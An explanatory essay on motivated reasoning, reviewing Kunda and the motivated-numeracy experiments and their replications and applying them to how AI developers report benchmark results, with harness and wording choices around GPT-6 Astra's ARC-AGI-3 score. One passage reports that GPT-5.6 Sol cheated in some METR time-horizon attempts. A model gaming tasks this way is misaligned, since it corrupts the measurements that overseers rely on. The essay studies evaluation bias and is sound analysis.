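# Motivated reasoning and biased reporting of evaluation results by technical experts

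## What motivated reasoning is, and where judgement enters an evaluation report

Motivated reasoning occurs when the conclusion a person wants affects how they weigh evidence. A smoker may be doing it when criticizing a study that links smoking to lung cancer, and so may a company scientist who sees no problems in a study of the company's own drug. People mostly do it without noticing. Psychologists have argued about it since at least the 1950s, and many of their experiments test members of the public on political questions such as gun control or climate change.

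Technical experts have more analytical skill than most people. Analytical skill is the ability to draw correct conclusions from data, and researchers measure it with tests of numeracy or cognitive reflection. People who cannot check the data themselves rely on experts' reports. Many experts also have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in an outcome that they ought to report impartially. This is normal in artificial intelligence, where the company that trains a model (the developer) usually also tests it and publishes the results.

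Researchers disagree about how skill affects a person in that position. Some think it helps people defend the conclusion they want. The best-known version of this idea is motivated numeracy, the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to protect beliefs they value. Others think skill mostly makes people more accurate, or that pay and role matter more than skill.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

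Much of the later research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which defines motivation broadly as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. A person's goal affects which beliefs and methods they bring to the problem. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and picks the methods that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and picks the methods most likely to produce it.

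On this account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe it only if they succeed. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. People search their memory for supporting facts and rules, and do not realise that a different wish would have led them to find different ones.

Her own experiments show both the effect and its limits. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. This difference appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. Men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing at stake, showed no such difference. In a later study with B. R. Sherman, readers with a reason to dislike a caffeine study rated its methods as less sound, including details such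 as the sample size. The same readers still rated the strong parts of the method above the weak parts, so they were biased even though they had read carefully.

A directional goal can improve someone's statistical reasoning. In one puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run was green, and most people estimate the chance that he is right while ignoring the base rate, which is how few cabs are green. Ginossar and Trope asked some participants to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, and those participants did use the base rate. Kunda is cautious about this result because the "lawyers" may just have searched harder, and not more one-sidedly. An accuracy goal reduces a bias only in people who already have a better method, recognise it as better and can call it to mind, which is one reason to expect analytical skill to help.

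Current usage is somewhat narrower. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, reserve the term for cases in which a directional goal dominates the wish to be accurate. They stress that one person can hold both goals at once, as most people who test a product for their employer presumably do. They report that the bias seems most common where information is ambiguous and easy to fit to a preferred conclusion.

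### What the likelihood ratio has to do with it

Disagreement alone is no sign of motivated reasoning, and Bayes' rule shows why. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the prior belief, which is what a person thought likely before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the weight of that evidence, measured as how many times more probable the evidence is under the hypothesis than under the alternative. The posterior odds express what the person should believe after seeing the evidence.

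Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, gives an example about climate change. Daphne starts with odds of 0.5 to 1, or 33%, that humans are the main cause. Rita starts at 0.01 to 1, or about 1%. Both read the same study and give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne moves to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and now believes the claim. Rita moves to 0.03 to 1, or about 3%, and still rejects it. They end further apart in percentage points than they began, though neither has treated the study unfairly. A third person, Ron, had already taken the study into account, so its likelihood ratio for him is 1 and he rightly keeps his odds the same.

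Reasoning is motivated when the likelihood ratio a person assigns to evidence depends on what they want to be true. Suppose ten equally good studies test a claim, and five support it and five count against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in its own direction. A reader who starts at even odds and weighs all ten alike ends at even odds. Another reader starts at the same odds but wants the claim to be true, and finds a reason to give each unwelcome study a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The five favourable studies each multiply the odds by 3, so this reader ends at 243 to 1 in favour of the claim, even though every change in the odds was based on evidence.

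Kahan uses the same equation to distinguish confirmation bias, in which the likelihood ratio depends on the prior belief rather than on the wish. It is easy to confuse with motivated reasoning because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. An experimenter can separate the two by changing what is at stake. Supporters of free markets, who tend to doubt climate change, rated the evidence for it as much stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technical fix that would need no limits on industry. This removed the threatening implication without changing their prior beliefs about the climate. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, instead count confirmation bias as a form of directional reasoning. Kahan's distinction is worth keeping when discussing experts, since a researcher can badly want a result that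 she does not expect.

People can make honest errors without wanting a particular conclusion to be true. Druckman and McGrath point to people who believe more firmly in climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. These people are updating on what they see, but a day's temperature is poor evidence of climate change.

Lying differs in another way, because the liar knows the statement is false, but the border is not sharp. May (2021), in *Bias in Science*, treats data fabrication as going well beyond bias, but he also describes experiments in which participants earned money for each maths problem they claimed to have solved. Most overstated their score, but only by a few problems. He thinks questionable research practices are similarly small departures from the rules, which people can justify to themselves or to their research group. Selective reporting, which means publishing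 the favourable results and leaving out others, is a common example. It can be deliberate deception, or the work of someone who sincerely thinks the missing experiment "didn't work".

The cleanest test for motivated reasoning follows from the equation. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that an experimenter should keep the evidence identical, change only what the participant stands to gain from it, and see whether the participant gives it a different weight. Researchers can rarely do this with data from outside the laboratory. People trust sources that share their views, so they may reject an unwelcome report because they wish it were false or because they sincerely doubt its source. Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the climate studies fit either explanation. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt by Celniker and Ditto to separate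 the effects of beliefs and wishes. Participants reported both what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, then judged a fictitious study's methods, some of them without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias.

AI researchers are not randomly assigned to companies that need a good result, so it is much easier to show that a published report favours the employer than to show that wanting a good result caused the bias. A reader who only needs to know how far to trust the reported number can often judge that without knowing the motive.

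### From a test run to a published sentence

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, often using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by improving the harness or allowing more attempts. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document with the model's test results and risks, alongside shorter and more promotional pages.

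Each stage involves analytic choices, which are defensible decisions about data, measures and methods that can change the result. A case from September 2026 shows how many there are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the company's new flagship model, states that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran the model and published its own account.

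Someone first chose which tests to show the reader. The announcement lists the ARC-AGI-3 score beside 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. All three scores are at or near the maximum. A high score on a narrow test still measures only performance on that test, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. It calls the result a major milestone but declines to call Astra a general intelligence.

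Judgement also enters in choosing which model's score to report. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Even a single released model can be run at different settings. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and the 99.9% comes from "high". The score at "max" was 98.6%, so choosing the best of the six added little in this case.

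The harness settings made a far bigger difference. ARC Prize used two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
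|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than it did at its best in the Standard harness. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. Both are reasonable things to measure, so 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct.

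OpenAI had argued for the more generous conditions two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post that is unusually informative about how such choices are made. The company was puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. Its staff read the attempts and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. They changed both settings. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

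It is unclear whether this was motivated reasoning. The technical argument is good, because the company uses both settings in its own products and a test without them understates what customers get. The model had also solved hard problems in mathematics, which gave the staff a legitimate reason to suspect the test. But the investigation started because the score was disappointingly low. One theory of motivated reasoning, which Hutmacher and colleagues trace to the psychologist Peter Ditto, is that people accept welcome evidence quickly and analyze unwelcome evidence more closely. A developer that audits every surprisingly low score, but few of the surprisingly high ones, will publish numbers that are too high on average even if each correction is right. The post describes only one audit, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI has this habit.

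The choice of how to score failures can decide an evaluation's result, although the rules of ARC-AGI-3 leave little room for judgement. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. In some attempts the model had cheated. METR's standard method counts those attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three estimates and said that it considered none of them robust, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have reported any one of them alone, with a footnote.

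Interpreting a score also requires a comparison, and choosing one takes judgement. After Astra's launch, its 99.9% was widely compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the figures came from different harnesses. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so Astra's is about eight times as high, rather than nearly thirteen. There is just as much choice in the human baseline. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Both can be true because the percentage score also depends on how many moves a player needs, but a model that scores 38% seems much closer to human performance when the baseline is 48%.

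Judgement also enters through the wording. OpenAI's sentence about Astra contains no false number, but it mentions neither the harness nor the 62.7%. Wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant, without false numbers, is usually called spin. A reader who took 99.9% for the like-for-like score would have been misled. An outside body had run the test, but that mattered little because OpenAI still wrote the sentence. Developers can also influence what outside evaluators write. In its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post, though the disclosure does not show that anyone changed the text.

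### Two directions of interest

So far the developer's interest has been in high scores, because a high capability score helps sell the model. On tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer has an interest in low scores, because a high score on, say, a test of the ability to break into computer systems can delay a release or oblige the company to restrict access. A developer can have both interests in the same skill. OpenAI advertises Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity, a field in which a very capable model is also a hazard.

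Whether a result is welcome can therefore depend on how it is used. A long time horizon helps to advertise a model. In METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, however, the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes was part of the case that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, and a much longer horizon would have made that case harder to argue. Elicitation matters most here, because a plain harness can hide much of a model's ability. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If the games had tested a dangerous ability, 13.3% would have been reassuring, and nobody would have had a commercial reason to question it.

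Interests other than the employer's can also bias a report. May sorts the ultimate goals of scientists into knowledge, ideology, credit and profit, and he argues that credit and profit generally outweigh ideology. A safety researcher at a developer might gain credit by finding a danger that costs the company money. Readers therefore need to investigate which way a given report is biased, because they can't infer it from who issued the report.

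### How a more biased expert can be more accurate

Bias and inaccuracy are different quantities, and a standard formula in statistics relates them:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Bias is the average amount by which a reporter's figures miss the truth in one direction. Variance measures how widely the figures scatter around their own average, and equals the standard deviation squared. The following numbers are made up to illustrate the difference, and describe people estimating a model's true score on a test, in points.

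| Reporter | Standard deviation | Bias | Error of one report | Error of the average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 4 | 1 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Skilled, moderate bias | 2 | 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 |
| Skilled, strong bias | 2 | 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 0.25 + 16 = 16.25 |

In a single report, the skilled reporter with a bias of 3 leans three times as far towards the wanted answer as the less skilled one, but is still more accurate, with an error of 13 against 17. This is because the reduction in error from less scatter is larger than the increase from more bias. The two reporters are equally accurate when the skilled reporter's bias is the square root of 13, about 3.6, and above that the skilled reporter is less accurate. Experts could therefore be both more biased and more accurate than laypeople, so evidence of one would not rule out the other.

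With many reports the order reverses, and the less skilled group is more accurate. Averaging 16 independent estimates divides the variance by 16 but leaves a shared bias unchanged. The less skilled group's error falls to 2, while the skilled group, with a bias of 3, still has an error of 9.25. With only two reports, the less skilled group already has the smaller error, at 9 against 11. A reader who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and keep all the benefit of the skill, but usually nobody knows the size.

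The calculation assumes that everyone in a group is biased in the same direction, which is plausible for colleagues who share an employer. If one skilled reporter is biased 3 points upward and another 3 points downward, the biases cancel, and the average of just those two reports has an error of 2, the same as the average of all 16 reports from the less skilled group.

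## The view that analytical skill helps people defend what they want to believe

In the last calculation, the made-up reporters' skill and bias were independent. Some psychologists think the two are linked in real people. In their view, someone with more analytical skill is better at finding reasons to reject unwelcome evidence, and so can end up more biased than someone with less.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) make the best-known case that analytical skill helps people defend what they want to believe, in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They ask why Americans still disagree about facts such as the cause of climate change when good evidence is easy to find. A popular answer is that most people understand science poorly and rely on quick intuitions. If that fully explained the disagreement, people who reason well should disagree less.

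Kahan and colleagues expect people with stronger analytical skills to disagree more, because of the incentives each person faces. One voter's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does that voter no harm. But a voter who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust, a good reputation and even work. So it makes sense for people to believe what their group believes, and those who reason well have more ways to keep believing it. In this sense, people on both sides of such disputes are "too rational".

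The claim applies only to facts that have become signs of group membership, which Kahan and colleagues think are few. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example, and on questions like that the researchers expect skill to make people's beliefs more accurate.

### One table of numbers, presented as two studies

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the experiment in April and May 2013. The researchers combined each person's party and ideology into a single scale of political outlook. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, including the three questions of the cognitive reflection test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. The average participant got 3.7 of the nine right.

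Each participant then read about one fictional study. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

Most people take one of two shortcuts with a table like this, and both make the cream seem to work. Some look along the top row and see that 223 is more than 75, but that row has no comparison group. Others look down the first column and see that 223 is more than 107, without accounting for the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

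The correct method is to compare the share of patients who improved in each group, as the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* does. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (75%) improved, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 who did not, so the patients who used the cream did worse. The researchers had picked the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

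The researchers made a second version by swapping the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. They made two more by relabelling the same numbers as a study of cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

| Condition | What the 223 counts | Quick answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash increases | Patients with the cream who got better | Cream helps | Cream makes rashes worse |
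| Rash decreases | Patients with the cream who got worse | Cream makes rashes worse | Cream helps |
| Crime increases | Cities with a ban where crime fell | Ban reduces crime | Ban increases crime |
| Crime decreases | Cities with a ban where crime rose | Ban increases crime | Ban reduces crime |

In the "crime increases" condition, the correct answer is welcome to most conservative Republicans, who tend to oppose gun control, and unwelcome to most liberal Democrats. The reverse is true in the "crime decreases" condition. The arithmetic is identical in all four conditions, so any difference between the political groups that appears only in the gun conditions must come from the topic.

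### The gap between partisans

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, which is worse than guessing. In the skin-cream conditions, more numerate participants did much better, although only 48% of those in the top half of the numeracy scale answered correctly. Among roughly the top tenth, who got seven or more of the numeracy problems right, 75% answered correctly. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

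In the gun conditions, only 57% of that top tenth answered correctly, and accuracy depended partly on politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare typical partisans who had solved three of the nine numeracy problems with partisans who had solved seven. Among the less numerate, people who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people who would not. The gap was 45 points among the more numerate, and this result gave motivated numeracy its name.

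The model also shows where the extra 20 points came from. The next table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the chance of a correct answer when numeracy rises from three problems right to seven. The margins are 95% intervals.

| | Correct answer welcome | Correct answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

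Numeracy clearly helped both groups when the correct answer suited them, but when it didn't, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Nothing in the table suggests that numerate people did worse than others, even with unwelcome data, so the 2013 Mother Jones headline "Science Confirms: Politics Wrecks Your Ability to Do Math" is misleading. Numerate people were further apart politically and, on average, more often right.

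The estimates are also imprecise. The increase in the gap was 20 points, plus or minus 16, and the top tenth of the sample was only about 110 people, spread over four conditions. Subtracting the figures in the table gives an increase of 29 points in the "crime decreases" condition but only 10 in "crime increases". Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result.

To the researchers' surprise, a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly in the "crime increases" condition than in the "crime decreases" condition. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a gun ban not to work. If so, people's prior beliefs, and not only their wishes, affected how they read the table. The experiment can't separate these two influences among partisans.

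### How a welcome first answer ends the search

The proposed mechanism can be illustrated with a liberal Democrat who is good with numbers and sees the "crime decreases" table. She first notices that crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban, so the ban seems to have backfired. She doesn't like this conclusion, so she looks again, notices that the two groups of cities differ in size, and works out the percentages. She finds that the ban reduced crime, which is both the correct answer and the one she wanted.

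When she sees the "crime increases" table, she concludes at first glance that the ban worked. She has no reason to doubt this, and careful reasoning takes effort, so she stops there and gets the wrong answer without using her numeracy.

A liberal Democrat who is poor with numbers dislikes the first conclusion just as much as a skilled one, and may try just as hard to check it, but is less likely to find the flaw and tends to get both tables wrong. In this account, both people want to reach the conclusion they favor, but only the skilled one can reliably do so through valid reasoning.

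Kahan and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that partisans ignored the numbers and gave their party's answer. If partisans had done this, the less numerate would have done as well as the numerate whenever the party's answer was correct, but they did much worse.

The mechanism also makes this kind of bias hard to spot from outside. When the numerate Democrat rejects her first impression, she is right, and she could explain her reasons to anyone. Her mistake is in the other case, where she did no checking.

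### Schooling, blind spots and arguments

Kahan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kahan that found a similar pattern. People with high scores on the cognitive reflection test were more inclined than others to accept or reject evidence according to their politics. That evidence contained no numbers, so the pattern does not depend on arithmetic.

Surveys show something similar for education. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) analysed answers from the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large, representative survey of Americans. They used three measures of education: level of schooling, whether people had taken science courses, and a test of science literacy. By at least two of these measures, more educated liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less educated ones about stem cell research,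 the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. Education did not widen the political gap on genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which were controversial but not party issues.

These survey results support the claim that skill increases disagreement only where group identity is involved, but less strongly than the experiment does. The effects were mostly small. For stem cell research, the interaction between politics and education accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation that the rest of the model left unexplained. The interaction was larger for climate change, but that analysis had only 141 respondents. Some questions were also ambiguous. A person who agreed that humans evolved from earlier species might have been stating a belief or just reporting what scientists think.

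A survey also can't show why the gap widens. Drummond and Fischhoff think educated people may be better at defending a position, as Kahan and colleagues would say. Education might instead increase confidence faster than knowledge, or make people more aware of which side their party has taken, and neither of these explanations requires skilled reasoning. Knowledge of the specific topic, which is closer to what an expert has, was not associated with greater polarization, though the survey measured it with only a few questions about the polar regions and nanotechnology.

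The bias blind spot is the tendency to notice bias more readily in other people than in oneself. Research on it suggests that skilled people mostly can't see their own biases, which makes those biases harder to correct. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on several measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. These people thought they were less biased than others, but they were generally no less prone to the biases tested.

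The study by West and colleagues supports the conclusion that when able people sincerely say their interests did not influence them, their word is poor evidence of it. But many people have taken the study to mean that intelligence makes bias worse. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objects that a magazine story about the study made this mistake. The commenter quotes West and colleagues' remark that their finding contradicts much of the literature, in which most biases weaken as ability rises.

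Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, try to explain this tendency by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. On their account, people who reason alone, expecting to defend an opinion later, look for supporting arguments and give little thought to the other side. They also tend to choose whatever is easiest to justify, even when another choice would be better. Someone writing an evaluation report knows that managers and critics will read it, and so reasons under these conditions.

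Claims about how reasoning evolved are hard to test, but this one has a consequence researchers can check. If people are lazy about their own arguments and demanding about other people's, a group whose members disagree should reason better than its members would alone. As The Wilson Quarterly (2011) summarises the theory, people without a challenger tend to settle for the handiest conclusion, which is often wrong, while groups come to accept the better arguments over time. The benefit depends on disagreement, so a team whose members all hope for the same result is likely to produce more arguments for it and few against it.

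### An expert with an unfavourable result

Suppose an expert has to report a test result that her employer won't like. If this view is right, she will examine it more closely than she would have examined a favourable one. Because she is skilled, she will find more of its real faults than a less able colleague would, and she will correct or exclude whatever she can justify. When a favourable result contains a fault, she will miss it about as often as the colleague, since neither of them looks for faults there.

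A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a test gives a score 10 points too low in 20% of cases, 10 points too high in another 20%, and the correct score otherwise. Testers want high scores. When there is a fault and they look for it, a skilled tester finds it 80% of the time and a less skilled one 20% of the time.

| Tester | Scores left too low | Scores left too high | Bias | Mean squared error |
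|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, checks only low scores | 16% | 20% | +0.4 | 36 |
| Skilled, checks only low scores | 4% | 20% | +1.6 | 24 |
| Skilled, checks every score | 4% | 4% | 0 | 8 |

With selective checking, the skilled tester's bias is four times as large as the less skilled tester's. Her individual reports are still more accurate, much as the numerate partisans were more often right. But she loses most of the accuracy her skill could have given her, since checking every score would have cut her error from 24 to 8. A reader who reviewed her corrections one by one would find nothing wrong with them. To detect the bias, the reader would need to know how often she had checked the good results.

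If Kunda is right that people need a persuasive case for what they want to believe, skill should bias an expert's report only when the results leave room for one. A skilled expert should report a clear, unfavourable result from a well-run test as it stands, and the bias should be largest where there are many analytic choices. The view also implies that experts who want opposite results will disagree more as their skill increases. If the most skilled experts agree regardless of what they hoped to find, the view is wrong about experts.

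The motivated numeracy experiment did not test whether analytical skill biases experts' reporting, because its participants were members of the public reading evidence, not experts reporting it. They read one table and chose one of two answers. They did not run the study, choose how to analyse it or write anything a critic could check. "High numeracy" meant solving seven of nine short word problems, and a professional statistician would probably read a two-by-two table correctly whatever its subject. The same mechanism could bias experts only on harder judgements, such as which harness to use or how to treat failed runs.

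The participants also had a different stake, which was their standing in a political group. An expert may instead be protecting a salary or an employer, or may only be doing a job, like debaters who come to believe the side they were given. Kahan and colleagues' argument from incentives also starts with people who face no consequences for being wrong, such as a voter with an opinion about gun control. It applies much less well to an engineer if outsiders can rerun her test and publish a different number, but somewhat better if only her employer has access to the model.

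## The view that analytical skill makes people more accurate

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that analytical skill mostly improves people's judgement, even on political questions. They accept that people favour conclusions they like, but doubt that skilled people do so more than others. If they are right, numerate people should read data more accurately than others, and by about the same margin whether or not they like the answer.

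Some of the evidence for this view comes from surveys of what people believe. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that liberals and conservatives disagreed very little on many supposedly divisive scientific issues, and that people who reasoned better tended to hold more pro-science beliefs. Tappin and colleagues (2020) found that people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test updated their political beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule. These results are in tension with the General Social Survey, where educated partisans disagreed more about climate change and evolution. But like the survey's findings, they are correlations, and people who reason well may have learned more science at school. The main argument has therefore been over whether other researchers can replicate the motivated numeracy experiment.

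### Repeating the experiment

The original experiment had two results. Partisans read the gun-control table more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics, and this difference was larger among more numerate people. Only the second result is evidence that skill amplifies bias, but researchers call both "motivated numeracy", so one paper can report a finding as a success while another reports the same finding as a failure.

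Four teams published versions of the experiment: Lind and colleagues (2018); Baker and colleagues (2020); Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*); and Persson and colleagues (2021).

| Study | Participants | Political topic | Gap between partisans | Wider among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 in Sweden | Refugees and crime | Yes | No, narrower |
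| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 online | Several, including gun control | Yes | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly British | Immigration policy | Yes | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Gun control | Yes | Not consistently |

The gap between partisans is therefore robust. In the Swedish study, 69.3% of participants answered correctly when the answer fitted their outlook and 50.5% when it did not (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*). The extra bias among numerate people did not appear reliably in any of the four studies.

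Some of these studies were poor tests of it, though. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half. They also asked participants to research the topic online for ten minutes before seeing the table, which might have changed how they reasoned. In the tables that Baker and colleagues used, comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer. Skilled people therefore had few wrong first impressions to correct, and Kahan's mechanism depends on such corrections.

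The study by Persson and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it was large and repeated the original design. The team also preregistered it, publishing their analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like.

Connor and colleagues also list four successful replications. Kahan and Peters repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people, and Nurse and Grant found the effect among 504 Australians reading about climate change. Washburn and Skitka studied several American controversies, and Khanna and Sood ran three experiments on gun laws. But Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, point out that Khanna and Sood had no participants with low numeracy and did not examine how numeracy interacts with ideology. Their experiments can be evidence of a gap between partisans,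 but they provide little evidence about whether skill widens it.

### A better sample of Americans

In 2017, Kahan and Peters disputed claims that the effect had failed to replicate. They argued that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, and that small samples of easily recruited people can miss the effect.

This objection was a good answer to the failure reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), which had only 55 participants. *Key Insight* (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017), a guest post on Kahan's blog, also questioned whether that study was a convincing replication. The objection was weaker against the larger studies that followed, but it still had some force because those studies had mostly recruited people online or outside the United States.

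For *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits its members by random sampling from the whole US population. They preregistered the study and, before running it, asked one of the original authors whether the panel was representative enough. The author confirmed that it was.

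In January 2022, each of 2,355 people received one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They stated their position on it, answered nine numeracy questions, and then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. The table had the same four numbers as the one in the original experiment.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy also improved accuracy, by 11.1 points per unit of the researchers' scale when the answer suited their politics and 11.0 points when it didn't. The partisan gap therefore stayed about the same size as numeracy increased.

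Results for the separate topics are less certain because each had only about 470 participants. On gun control, the partisan gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it. This is the opposite of the original finding, but the difference was not statistically significant. On taxation, the gap widened with numeracy, as in the original finding, but this could also easily be due to chance.

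The 2023 study answers the objection about sampling. Someone who still believes numeracy widens the gap among Americans in general needs another explanation for why the effect did not appear. The effect may have faded since 2013, or it may depend on details of the procedure. In either case, it would not be a general fact about how skilled people reason.

### A dollar for the right answer

Participants in these experiments usually gain nothing by being accurate, so numerate people might be just as able to read unwelcome data as welcome data but not bother. Chung and colleagues tested this in May 2021, when mask mandates divided Americans along party lines. They showed 3,050 people a table about whether cities with a mandate had more or fewer COVID-19 cases. They promised about two thirds of the participants a dollar for a correct answer before showing them the table.

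The table below shows the accuracy their statistical model predicts for less numerate people, who solved about one of six numeracy problems, and for more numerate people, who solved about four.

| Participants | Unwelcome answer | Welcome answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 45% | 4 |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 49% | 15 |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 39% | −1 |
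| More numerate, paid | 40% | 49% | 9 |

Payment did not raise overall accuracy. It may have narrowed the gaps slightly. The researchers had expected it to narrow them more for numerate people, but it did not. Most participants may not have known how to read the table even if they wanted the dollar, and a dollar is a small reward for difficult work.

The study by Chung and colleagues is at most weak evidence that skill widened the gap. The gap was wider among numerate people by about 12 points without pay and 10 points with it, roughly half the increase in the original study. Only the increase in the paid group was statistically significant at the 5% level, perhaps because that group was twice as large, and the researchers' main statistical tests found no significant effect in either group. Chung and colleagues conclude that they did not confirm motivated numeracy, and Stagnaro and colleagues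 count the study among the failures to replicate it.

The order of the questions also mattered. When participants took the numeracy test before seeing the table, their politics had no detectable effect on accuracy. Stagnaro and colleagues also gave the numeracy test first, and their participants were still biased by 9 points. A defender of motivated numeracy could argue that the arithmetic had made these participants more careful, but it cannot have removed the bias altogether.

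Politically disputed topics do not always produce partisan bias. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, which were among the most disputed topics in American politics. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, so there was no partisan bias for analytical skill to increase.

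### What people already believed

Even if numerate partisans do disagree more, the cause may be their prior beliefs rather than their wishes. Stagnaro and colleagues raise the possibility that people who reason well rely more on their prior beliefs, and that these beliefs happen to differ between the parties.

Prior beliefs can reasonably affect which answers a person checks, even in a task that asks only what a table shows. Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a study of a gun ban would find the ban useless. At first glance, the table seems to show that the ban worked. If first glances at tables like this are right 60% of the time, the glance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds that the table shows a working ban are then 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375 to 1, which is a probability of about 27%. Her first impression is probably wrong, so she has good reason to do the arithmetic.

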